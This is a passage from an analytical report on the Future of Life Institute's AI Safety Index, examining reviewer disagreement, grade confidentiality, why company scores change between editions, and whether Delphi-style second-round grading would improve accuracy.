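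The first C describes what the whole panel thinks. If one of the three reviewers were replaced by someone who gave an A, the company would rise to a C+, and if the replacement gave an F, it would fall to a D+. The second C depends much more on who the reviewers are. If the reviewer who gave the F were replaced by someone who gave an A, the grade would rise to a B+, and if the reviewer who gave the A were replaced by someone who gave an F, it would fall to an F.

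The two grades therefore support different conclusions. It is reasonable to treat the first company as mediocre by this panel's standards, although three people who read the same grading sheet could all be wrong. The second company may not be mediocre. It could have an excellent legal structure and a terrible record with whistleblowers, with each reviewer caring about a different one. The average is of little use to an investor or a regulator who doesn't know what the A and the F were for.

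In Winter 2025, DeepSeek and Meta both received an F for Existential Safety, even though at least one reviewer gave Meta a higher grade. DeepSeek scored 0.00, which is possible only if every reviewer gave it an F. Meta scored 0.33. With six graders, that means five Fs and a C, four Fs and two Ds, or four Fs, a D+ and a D-.

### What the comments show

In Summer 2026, the best remaining evidence of disagreement is FLI's summary of what reviewers wrote about each domain. FLI attributes 15 of the points in it to a specific or approximate number of reviewers:

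| Domain | One reviewer | Two reviewers | "Several" or "multiple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety Frameworks | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Current Harms | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Existential Safety | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Governance and Accountability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 1 | 3 |

In nearly 20 other places, FLI refers simply to "reviewers", which could mean two people or all seven. It reports a split only once, saying that "reviewers diverged" over how to treat companies with no whistleblowing record.

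The 11 points from single reviewers don't show that the other six disagreed. They may have agreed without saying so, or never graded that domain. The 11 points could also come from many reviewers or mostly from one who writes long comments.

FLI's key findings, the part that most people read, are less precise than its domain summary about how many reviewers held a view. In the domain summary, one reviewer calls Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". In the key findings, "panelists" judge the efforts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to be "entirely inadequate", and FLI omits the word "sensible". Similarly, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI attributes this view to "reviewers" in the key findings and to the whole panel in the conclusion.

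A reader of the key findings would think that the panel had reached a shared verdict, but the domain summary supports attributing it to only one reviewer. Other reviewers may have made the same points in comments that FLI didn't publish.

Some comments reveal disagreements that the grades alone wouldn't show. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, as support for outside safety research. Two reviewers questioned whether companies should get credit for this, because they thought the releases might do more harm than good. Releasing weights could therefore raise a company's grade with one reviewer and lower it with another.

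The comments can't replace the grades, however. Reviewers didn't have to write any, and FLI chose which to quote. Even if FLI meant to represent the panel honestly, quoting the most striking sentences could make the reviewers look more critical, or more united, than they were. Harsh words also don't correspond to a particular grade. A reviewer who finds a plan "sensible but entirely inadequate" could reasonably give it a C, a D or an F.

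### Reasons for confidentiality

FLI doesn't explain in its methodology why it keeps reviewers' grades confidential, but there are good reasons to, the most obvious being that reviewers can be more candid. An academic who gives a company an F may later want that company's research funding, early access to its models, or jobs there for students. Companies could also complain to a reviewer's university, which may have its own partnerships with them. Yi Zeng works in Beijing, and three of the nine companies on the 2026 scorecard are Chinese, so he could face pressure that reviewers in Montreal don't.

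Confidentiality may matter even more for lenient reviewers. Someone who gives an AI company a B when everyone else gives it a D risks being called naive or accused of having been bought. Without confidentiality, reviewers might move their grades towards what they expect the others to give, and the panel would appear to agree more than it does.

Some reviewers, though, don't need the protection. In 2024, Krueger told the Future of Life Institute that it was "horrifying" that companies had no strategy for averting a disaster that their own leaders predict. In a statement the institute published with the 2026 grades, Russell accused companies of planning to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Neither statement names a company or reveals a grade, but both men would probably be willing to put their names to a D.

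Research from other fields suggests that the concern about candour is partly justified. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomised trial at the medical journal BMJ in which manuscript authors would learn the names of some reviewers but not others. Signing did not significantly affect the quality of the reviews or what the reviewers recommended, but 35% of those asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of the rest. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) reports that policymakers at the US Federal Reserve voiced less disagreement in meetings once they knew that the transcripts would become public.

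Both studies are about attaching names to opinions. They give FLI good reason not to force its reviewers to sign their grades, especially since it relies on volunteers and might struggle to replace those who refuse. They are much less relevant to whether FLI should publish statistics that don't name anyone.

### What FLI could publish

Confidentiality isn't all or nothing. FLI could choose from at least six levels of disclosure:

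| Disclosure | What readers would learn | Risk of exposing a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graders in each domain | How many opinions a grade rests on | Almost none |
| One standard deviation per domain, pooled across companies | How much reviewers generally disagree | Very low |
| Highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain | Which grades are most disputed | Low to moderate |
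| All grades for each company in each domain, without names | Whether the panel split into camps or had one outlier | Moderate if few people graded the domain |
| Each reviewer's full set of grades under a code letter | Who is strict, and who ranks companies unusually | High |
| Signed dissents | Why a reviewer disagreed | Certain, but voluntary |

The number of people who graded a domain is the main factor in how easily someone could identify a reviewer. Suppose FLI published the grades C, C and F for a company in one domain. If outsiders didn't know who had graded that domain, they could suspect any of the seven panel members of giving the F. If they knew the names of the three graders, they would have a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Each reviewer who gave a C would know that one of the other two gave the F.

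Outsiders would probably suspect whichever reviewer had criticised the industry most strongly in public. This could be unfair, since that reviewer may have given one of the Cs.

With only three graders, if FLI published each company's average and standard deviation, readers would know nearly as much as if it had listed the grades. For example, three grades that average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.73 must be either A, D, D or B, B, F.

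Code letters are riskier because they link one person's grades together. If "Reviewer E" graded only the two domains that involve company policy and transparency, readers would look among the panel's few governance specialists. Once they identified Reviewer E from one grade, they would know all of that person's other grades. Without code letters, outsiders couldn't calculate the intraclass correlation or measure how strict each reviewer is, but FLI could do these calculations itself and publish only the results.

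No format can hide individual reviewers' grades when they are unanimous, such as when every reviewer gives a company an F. But FLI already revealed unanimous Fs for DeepSeek in Winter 2025 by publishing a score of 0.00, and reviewers who all gave the same grade at least can't be singled out.

The first two options in the table seem clearly worth adopting. To pool the standard deviations for a domain, FLI would square the figure for each of the nine companies, average the squares and take the square root:

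Pooled standard deviation = √((s₁² + s₂² + … + s₉²) ÷ 9)

This would give six numbers for the whole index, one per domain, each based on at least 27 grades if three or more reviewers graded every company in that domain. Readers would find it very hard to work out any one reviewer's grade from these numbers, and could use them in place of the 0.8 assumed in the previous section.

The case for publishing each company's individual grades without reviewers' names is less clear. Publishing them would be reasonable in domains with five or more graders, where an unusual grade is harder to trace, as long as FLI listed the grades from highest to lowest instead of in a fixed order of reviewers. FLI should also ask the panel first, because reviewers agreed to grade on the understanding that their grades would stay confidential.

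Signed dissents would show why reviewers disagreed, which no statistic can do. A reviewer who thought Mistral deserved better than an F for governance could explain why in a paragraph, and readers could judge the argument. Writing one would be optional, so the risk of losing volunteers would be small. But the dissents would come mostly from confident people with secure jobs, and a lack of dissents wouldn't prove that the panel agreed.

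### Two bodies that disclose more

Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index is structured similarly to FLI's index. It scores about 180 countries from 0 to 100 by averaging up to 13 assessments and surveys from other institutions, and leaves out any country with fewer than three. Transparency International publishes the number of sources, the standard error and a 90% confidence interval beside each score. It also releases a spreadsheet of each source's scores and identifies which changes over time are statistically significant.

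FLI could copy most of this format, but publishing a professor's grade would expose that person to pressure. Transparency International doesn't have this problem because its sources are organisations such as the World Bank. People also might not use the extra information. News stories about the corruption index still tend to focus on a country's rank and leave out the confidence interval.

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are closer to FLI's panel, because their members are individual experts, many of them academics. The FDA may ask a committee whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. When the agency calls a vote, members vote at the same time, and it then puts each member's name and vote on the public record. Members usually explain their votes.

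Until 2007, members of FDA committees often voted one after another, so early votes could sway later ones. To prevent this, the FDA made voting simultaneous, and it continued to publish the votes. FLI's reviewers already grade separately, so publishing their grades afterwards couldn't influence the grades in that edition, though it might make reviewers more cautious in the next one.

The recorded votes have sometimes been very useful. In November 2020, an FDA committee considered whether the evidence showed that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was effective. On the main question, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned in protest. Because the votes were public, anyone could see that the agency had overruled a nearly unanimous committee rather than an evenly split one.

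Publishing names is easier to justify for the FDA than for FLI. The FDA's committees advise a government on decisions that affect patients, and the agency screens members for financial conflicts before each meeting. FLI's reviewers are volunteers for a private organisation. But the FDA's experience shows that many experts will put their names to controversial judgments about powerful companies.

### SaferAI's reasons

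SaferAI discloses almost the opposite of what FLI does. It publishes full reasons for each final score, so a company can see which passage of its safety framework earned 25% on a criterion and argue that it deserved 50%. FLI's reviewers don't give companies reasons this specific. However, SaferAI doesn't publish the scores its researchers gave before discussing them. If one researcher had started at 10% and another at 75%, readers would see only the final score and the reasons for it.

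## When a grade changes between editions, what has changed?

A company's grade can change between editions even if its safety practices stay the same. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have added an indicator, a reviewer may have left, or the company may have ignored the survey. FLI says that keeping its indicators "largely stable" lets it track how companies' practices evolve and makes "genuine progress" visible. The published grades only partly support this. Most scores barely moved between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and it is hard to tell how much of the two largest changes, for xAI and DeepSeek, was due to anything the companies did.

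### Scores in all four editions

The 2024 figures in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and the rest come from FLI's later scorecards.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
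| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Companies that appeared in consecutive editions gained 0.32 on average in Summer 2025 and 0.24 in Winter 2025, then lost 0.16 in Summer 2026.

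Some companies' score changes look odd. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55, all within a year. Z.ai's fell by 0.49, rose by 0.50, and then fell by 0.24. Safety practices don't usually swing back and forth like this, and neither company published a safety framework at any point. Anthropic's score, by contrast, has stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 for three editions.

### Six possible causes

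| Cause | Example from the FLI index |
|---|---|
| Company conduct | Anthropic began training on users' conversations by default in August 2025, which lowered its Current Harms grade |
| New evidence or survey answers | Google DeepMind answered the Winter 2025 survey, having skipped the previous one, and described a whistleblowing policy it had not published |
| Indicators | FLI first counted military work in Summer 2026, although companies began dropping their bans on it in 2024 |
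| Panel membership | Two reviewers left and one joined before Summer 2026 |
| Reviewers' standards | The same reviewer may expect more of a company in 2026 than in 2025 |
| Letter cut-offs | OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and its letter dropped from C+ to C |

Most readers want to know only about changes in company conduct. New evidence is a borderline case, because a company that reveals a good policy has become more open, but the policy may be years old.

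### From Winter 2025 to Summer 2026

| Company | Change in score | Change in letter | Change in rank | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | -0.01 | None (C+) | None (1st) | Both times |
| OpenAI | -0.03 | C+ to C | None (2nd) | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | -0.07 | None (C) | None (3rd) | Both times |
| Meta | +0.22 | D to D+ | 6th to 4th | Only in 2026 |
| Z.ai | -0.24 | D to D- | None (5th) | Both times |
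| Alibaba Cloud | -0.11 | None (D-) | 8th to 6th | Neither time |
| xAI | -0.52 | D to F | 4th to 7th | Only in Winter 2025 |
| DeepSeek | -0.55 | D to F | 7th to 8th | Neither time |

The average fall of 0.16 comes mostly from xAI and DeepSeek. Without them the fall is 0.04, so these grades are weak evidence that the industry as a whole got worse.

Letter grades are a poor guide to how much a score has changed. FLI puts a downward arrow beside OpenAI, which lost 0.03, because its score crossed a cut-off between grades. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11, but neither crossed a cut-off, so neither has a downward arrow.

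Ranks are even more misleading. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated the company in fourth place from the one in eighth, so small differences could move a company several places. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made Meta's rise from sixth to fourth a key finding, and Axios repeated it. But Meta would have come fourth in 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10. Alibaba Cloud also climbed two places, even though its score fell. DeepSeek's score fell the most of any company's, but it lost only one place, and FLI doesn't mention the fall in its key findings.

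Even under the more optimistic estimate of the margin of error given earlier, a company's grade would have to change by about 0.45 to stand out from the difference expected between two separately chosen panels. Only the grades of xAI and DeepSeek changed that much. This threshold is probably too strict, because six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served in Winter 2025, and a reviewer who is equally harsh on a company both times doesn't change its grade.

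An overall score can also stay steady while the domain scores change more. OpenAI's grade fell in Risk Assessment, in Governance and Accountability and in Information Sharing, and rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from a B to a C+, yet FLI reports that OpenAI "now leads" in that domain. It took the lead because Anthropic's score fell further.

At least six of the eight companies scored lower in Risk Assessment than in the earlier edition, and only Meta certainly scored higher. The six indicators in that domain were the same in both editions. Stricter grading could explain such a widespread fall, and the reviewers may have had good reason to be stricter. FLI notes that in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Tests that were adequate for a weaker model may not be adequate for Mythos. If so, a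 company could deserve a lower grade for doing exactly what it did in 2025.

### xAI: conduct or silence?

Since FLI gave only domain letters in Summer 2026, the changes below are ranges, which assume that it still rounds scores down.

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.18 (D) | D- | -0.48 to -0.19 |
| Current Harms | 0.57 (F) | F | -0.57 to +0.12 |
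| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 (D+) | D | -0.50 to -0.21 |
| Existential Safety | 0.40 (F) | F | -0.40 to +0.29 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.20 (D) | F | -1.20 to -0.51 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 (C) | D | -1.20 to -0.91 |

xAI's overall fall of 0.52 corresponds to about 3.1 points spread over the six domains. Governance and Accountability and Information Sharing together account for roughly half to three-quarters of it.

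The worst new evidence about xAI's conduct is in a different domain, Current Harms. Reviewers criticised the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material with its Grok model, and the use of Grok to make fake nude images of people, including minors. But xAI already had an F in that domain, with a score of 0.57. Even if every reviewer had given it the lowest possible grade in 2026, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.1. On this scale, a company's score can hardly fall further in a domain it has already failed, even if its conduct gets worse.

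The missing survey response probably affected xAI's governance grade most. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited it with using its survey answers to describe who oversees whistleblowing, how investigations stay independent and what protections employees have. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, and it received an F. FLI names no new failure by xAI in its governance summary. xAI may well still have the policy it described, and reviewers may just have had less evidence of it.

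Answering the survey is one of the indicators in Information Sharing. If the indicators were weighted equally, going from an A to an F on that one would lower the domain grade by 0.4 points, less than half of xAI's fall. FLI's other criticisms in the domain, such as the gap between Elon Musk's statements and the company's behaviour, could explain some of the rest.

If the missing survey caused all of the fall in governance and 0.4 points of the fall in Information Sharing, it would explain between 0.15 and 0.27 points of the overall fall of 0.52. This rough estimate may overstate the effect on governance, but it leaves out survey questions that inform other domains. For example, reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and the survey includes questions about safety teams.

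DeepSeek answered neither survey, yet its score fell by slightly more than xAI's, so a large fall in 2026 can happen without a change in survey response. Refusing to answer was xAI's choice, and FLI is entitled to count it. But the overall grade doesn't distinguish a company that stops answering questions from one that stops testing its models.

### Anthropic's better grade for a weaker promise

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a commitment to pause development unilaterally with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer criticised this sharply, and FLI recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-.

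The rise may have been as small as 0.05, since Anthropic scored 2.65 in Winter 2025 and a B- starts at 2.70. The largest rise consistent with a B- is 0.34.

Reviewers also praised Anthropic's framework as the most detailed of all, and credited it with a named officer responsible for the policy, third-party checks on whether the company follows its procedures, and outside reviews of its risk reports. Not all of this was new, since the Future of Life Institute had already mentioned independent audit provisions in Winter 2025.

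The average grade can rise even when one reviewer objects strongly. In an invented panel of four, three reviewers give a B- in the earlier edition and the fourth gives a C+, which averages 2.60, a C+. In the next edition, the three give a B because the new detail impresses them, while the fourth gives a C because the promise is weaker. The average is now 2.75, a B-.

This outcome is more likely because none of the four indicators in this domain covers whether the framework is weaker than the one it replaced. FLI tells reviewers to grade against absolute standards, so a reviewer could believe, without contradiction, that version 3.0 was a step backwards and that it still deserved a B-.

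According to FLI, three other companies weakened their promises to pause as well, and their grades did not move together either:

| Company | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.62) | C- |

Only Google DeepMind's letter grade fell. The retreat from pausing was one of FLI's most prominent findings in 2026, but these grades alone do not show it.

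### Adding incidents and military work to Current Harms

The two indicators FLI added in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, are both in Current Harms. One would expect them to lower grades, because they mostly record bad news.

| Company | Winter 2025 (7 indicators) | Summer 2026 (9 indicators) | Change in domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.43) | B- | Up by at least 0.27 |
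| OpenAI | C- (1.77) | C | Up by at least 0.23 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.10) | C | Unclear |
| Z.ai | D (1.00) | C- | Up by at least 0.70 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ (1.43) | C- | Up by at least 0.27 |
| Meta | D+ (1.33) | D- | Down by at least 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | D+ (1.67) | D- | Down by at least 0.68 |
| xAI | F (0.57) | F | Unclear |

Four companies' grades improved, and only two clearly got worse. Anthropic got a better grade even though it was the only company whose military work reviewers explicitly weighed, and OpenAI got a better grade despite lawsuits over users' suicides.

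The new indicators may have lowered these grades while something else raised them by more. For example, reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results, and newer models may have scored better. Reviewers were also free to give the new indicators little weight. And because reviewers had considered incidents before there was an indicator for them, the new indicator partly formalised what the panel was doing for OpenAI. In Winter 2025, FLI was already urging OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims.

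A different set of graders could also have had a large effect on the scores. Probably only three people graded this domain in Winter 2025. Replacing one of them with someone a full letter more lenient would raise every company's score by 0.33. A more lenient grader can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's and DeepSeek's scores fell.

The new indicators alone could lower a company's grade. Suppose a reviewer weights everything equally and a company averages 2.7 on the seven old indicators. If it gets an F on both new ones, its average falls to 2.1. Its domain grade then drops from a B- to a C and its overall score falls by 0.1, even if its behavior hasn't changed.

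A reader comparing the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions could also mistake an old incident for a new one. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, had sued OpenAI by August 2025, before FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Winter edition, but the case counts under the new indicator in the Summer edition.

FLI can't remove the effect of the two added indicators, because reviewers gave one letter grade for the whole domain. It could have asked them for two grades in 2026, one based on the original seven indicators and one on all nine.

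### How stable is the index?

The number of indicators has gone from 42 to 33, 35 and 37, but the totals make the recent editions look less stable than they are. Of the 33 indicators in Summer 2025, FLI kept 31 for Winter 2025 and added four. It then kept all 35 and added two. So 31 of the current 37 have been in place for three editions, which is a fair basis for calling them "largely stable". (FLI's own account for Winter 2025 is that it kept "32 out of 34", but with the additions it lists, that would make 36 indicators instead of 35.)

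Comparisons with 2024 are much weaker because FLI removed at least nine indicators after that edition. FLI's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), nevertheless described some companies as "making incremental progress".

Much of that apparent progress came from one domain, which FLI called Transparency and Communication in 2024 and Information Sharing in Summer 2025. In seven months, Anthropic rose from a D+ to an A-, OpenAI from a D- to a B, and Google DeepMind from a D to a B. Google DeepMind's gain there added at least 0.28 to its overall score, which rose by only 0.21, so its scores in the other five domains fell on balance. The 2024 deduction for ignoring FLI's survey explains little of the three companies' gains, since it usually lowered the domain score by only 0.3 or 0.4. It seems unlikely that all three became so much more open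 so quickly, and FLI's changes to the domain probably explain a good part of the gains.

Indicators can also stay the same while everything around them changes. Between Summer and Winter 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.50 and 0.65, while the other five companies gained 0.11 on average. At least three changes in method could have helped the two Chinese companies:

- FLI gave reviewers notes on Chinese regulation for the first time, to reduce what it called "systematic bias in grading".
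- Yi Zeng, who works in Beijing, joined the panel.
- FLI dropped two tests of how well models resist attack. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute had told DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", meaning that users could easily bypass its safeguards.

DeepSeek may have improved its practices too, and FLI credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking out more about risks. But FLI was still assessing R1, which DeepSeek had released in January 2025, before FLI began collecting evidence for the Summer edition. If the earlier grades were biased against Chinese companies, correcting that bias made the Winter 2025 grades more accurate but harder to compare with the Summer ones.

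The fall in Anthropic's governance grade is also hard to explain. The grade went from an A- in Summer 2025 to a B- in Winter 2025, a loss of at least 0.88 in the domain score. Yet in the Winter report, FLI listed governance among Anthropic's areas of progress because the company had shared more about its whistleblowing policy. FLI had moved lobbying out of the domain, but with equal weights this could explain a fall of 0.15 at most. The details Anthropic shared may have been unimpressive, or different people may have graded the domain.

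With four graders per domain, replacing one of them in all six domains with someone a full letter stricter would lower every company's score by 0.25. In 2026 only xAI's and DeepSeek's scores changed by more than that. The other six companies' scores didn't all fall, so the panel as a whole probably didn't become much stricter, though its strictness may have changed in particular domains.

### SaferAI's change of scope

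SaferAI has had a similar problem. For its 2024 edition, its researchers scored companies on all their public documents. In 2025 they scored only the safety frameworks, and the scores of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both fell.

This narrower scope could have lowered their scores even if their practices hadn't changed. A company that described a good procedure in a research paper but not in its framework would have earned credit for it in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a lot of safety research, so they could have lost more credit than most companies.

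SaferAI changed its method between the 2024 and 2025 editions, although it states that its method stays fixed. That statement may be accurate if it refers only to the method used since 2025. A company whose score fell between those two editions could reasonably object if someone cited the drop as evidence that it had become less careful.

SaferAI could find out what changed more easily than FLI could. Old frameworks remain available and its criteria are in writing, so its researchers could score the 2024 frameworks with the 2025 method and publish the results side by side. They would still have to make sure they hadn't become stricter about what counts as "partially" addressing a criterion.

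### Separating the causes

The most informative method would be for FLI to have the Summer 2026 panel grade the evidence in the Winter 2025 grading sheets. Any difference from the original grades would come from the reviewers, because the evidence would be identical.

Here is how FLI could break down the change in an invented company's overall score:

| Who grades what | Score | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
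| Old panel grades the old evidence (the published score) | 2.00 | – | – |
| Newcomers grade the old evidence; returning reviewers' original grades stand | 1.90 | -0.10 | Panel membership |
| Returning reviewers grade the old evidence again | 1.80 | -0.10 | Reviewers' standards |
| New panel grades new public evidence on the old indicators | 2.00 | +0.20 | Conduct and public disclosure |
| New panel also sees the company's survey answers | 2.10 | +0.10 | Survey answers |
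| New panel grades all the evidence on the new indicators (the published score) | 1.90 | -0.20 | Indicators |

The published score falls from 2.00 to 1.90, and the letter from a C to a C-, because a stricter panel and new indicators more than offset the company's gains. Better public evidence about the company raised its score by 0.20, and its survey answers added another 0.10, so a news report that the company had slipped would be misleading.

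The order of the steps can affect the answer. If the old panel cared less about the new indicators than the new panel does, the indicators' effect would look smaller if they were added before the panel changed than after. FLI could calculate the effects in several orders and average them, but that would take even more grading. The fourth row still combines changes in conduct with changes in disclosure. To separate them, FLI would have to record when each practice began as well as when the company revealed it.

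Regrading has practical problems too. Returning reviewers may remember their old grades and repeat them, which would hide a change in standards. Knowledge of later events may also affect the new grades. For example, a reviewer grading Anthropic's 2025 framework today may mark it down because the company has since weakened its promise to pause.

Regrading would also be a lot of work for volunteers. A reviewer who covers every domain would have to give 48 grades to regrade all eight companies from Winter 2025, but only 18 to regrade one strong, one average and one weak company. That smaller sample would probably be enough to detect a general change in strictness. The sheets are public, so outsiders could also recruit their own panel to grade both sets.

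An easier method would use the individual grades FLI already has. FLI could compare the two editions using only reviewers who graded the same domain both times, and only domains whose indicators hadn't changed. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, that would cover every domain except Current Harms. The calculation would take an afternoon. It would remove the effect of changes in panel membership, but not the effect of returning reviewers becoming stricter.

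Only one reviewer was new in 2026, so FLI would have to take care not to reveal that reviewer's grades. For example, if the three returning reviewers averaged 2.00 for a company in some domain and the full panel of four averaged 2.25, anyone could work out that the newcomer gave a B. FLI could avoid this by publishing one figure per domain, averaged over all the companies.

Finally, each edition could come with a change log. It would list the indicators that FLI added, removed, moved or reworded; the number of graders who joined or left in each domain; the companies that started or stopped answering the survey; the models that FLI assessed; and the main new facts about each company, with their dates. Much of this information is already in FLI's reports, but readers have to compare two documents of more than 100 pages to find it.

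*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) offers a partial model by stating which three of its five steps changed since the previous edition: the choice of indicators, the choice of companies and the way it gathered information. Readers can't tell from this how much of a company's lower score is due to the new method, but they have reason not to attribute the whole drop to a change in the company.

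## Would discussion and second-round grading improve the grades?

FLI's reviewers grade separately, and FLI doesn't describe a stage where they see one another's grades and can change their own. Adding such a stage would probably correct some misreadings of the evidence. It would also bring the grades closer together, but closer grades aren't necessarily more accurate.

Delphi, the IDEA protocol and the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method are well-known procedures in which experts judge a question privately, see how the others judged it, and then judge it again. The procedures differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and what the organiser does if they still disagree.

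### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. A typical study has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the same questions alone, often with reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary without names. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, it typically gives the average or median answer and the spread, often with the expert's own earlier answer and some of the panel's comments.
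3. The experts answer again, and may keep their first answer.
4. The organiser runs more rounds if needed, then combines the final answers.

In a classic Delphi study, the experts never meet. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes anonymity as a way to reduce the influence of powerful or dogmatic people. If FLI's panelists saw each other's grades without names, they couldn't defer to the co-author of the standard AI textbook, because they wouldn't know which grade was his.

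Many organisers of Delphi studies aim for consensus, but how much they find depends partly on how they measure it. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of three rating scales in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least. FLI's scale has 13 steps from A+ to F, so FLI would need to decide what counts as agreement before seeing any grades.

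### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert investigates the question alone and makes a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates without names and leads a discussion, in a meeting or in writing. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the second-round estimates.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses IDEA, states that experts don't have to reach consensus or even change their estimates.

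Experts using IDEA also give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. An FLI reviewer could write "probably a C, but anywhere from a D+ to a B-", so readers could tell a confident C from a guess.

### The RAND/UCLA method

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed this method in the 1980s to decide when a medical procedure is appropriate. The organisers give a panel, often of nine people, a review of the evidence and a long list of specific types of patient. For each type, panellists privately rate the procedure from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms). They then meet, see the anonymous spread of ratings, discuss the cases where they differ, and privately rate everything again.

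The method has a formal definition of disagreement. A nine-member panel disagrees if at least three people give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give a rating from 7 to 9. The verdict depends on both the median and this test:

| Median rating | No disagreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Appropriate | Uncertain |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 1 to 3 | Inappropriate | Uncertain |

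Suppose the ratings are 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, which would normally mean "appropriate", but three people gave very low ratings, so the verdict is "uncertain". FLI has no equivalent rule and would publish the average, 6.0.

The three procedures deal with the same problems in different ways:

| Problem | Delphi | IDEA | RAND/UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread evidence | Experts see others' reasons | Experts discuss the evidence | Experts share an evidence review and discuss it |
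| Different readings of the question | Organiser can reword it between rounds | Experts settle its meaning in discussion | Organiser defines very specific cases |
| Deference to prominent members | Experts never meet | Estimates stay anonymous | Ratings stay anonymous, but experts meet |
| Forced consensus | Depends on the organiser | Nobody has to agree | Disagreement is an accepted result |

### Do second-round estimates get closer to the truth?

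Nobody knows the correct grade for Anthropic, so the best evidence comes from questions whose answers researchers could later check. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 facts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on a particular reef. The participants discussed their estimates by email in eight groups, and 58 completed the second round. The researchers could eventually check 13 of the answers.

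Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' averages benefited less. Six of the eight groups improved, but when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

Averaging reduced error more than discussion did. Before any discussion, the median group's error was about 24% lower than the median individual's. The second round reduced the groups' error by about a further 13%. FLI already averages its grades, so it gets the larger benefit.

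Some of the biggest individual gains in accuracy came from fixing misunderstandings. One participant predicted a starfish count of 60, apparently after confusing it with the percentage of coral cover, and later corrected it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. An FLI reviewer could make a similar mistake by misreading a benchmark on which lower scores are better, and a colleague might spot it.

The study had no control group that revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come just from participants thinking about the questions twice. A second round of grading without discussion would be much easier for FLI to arrange.

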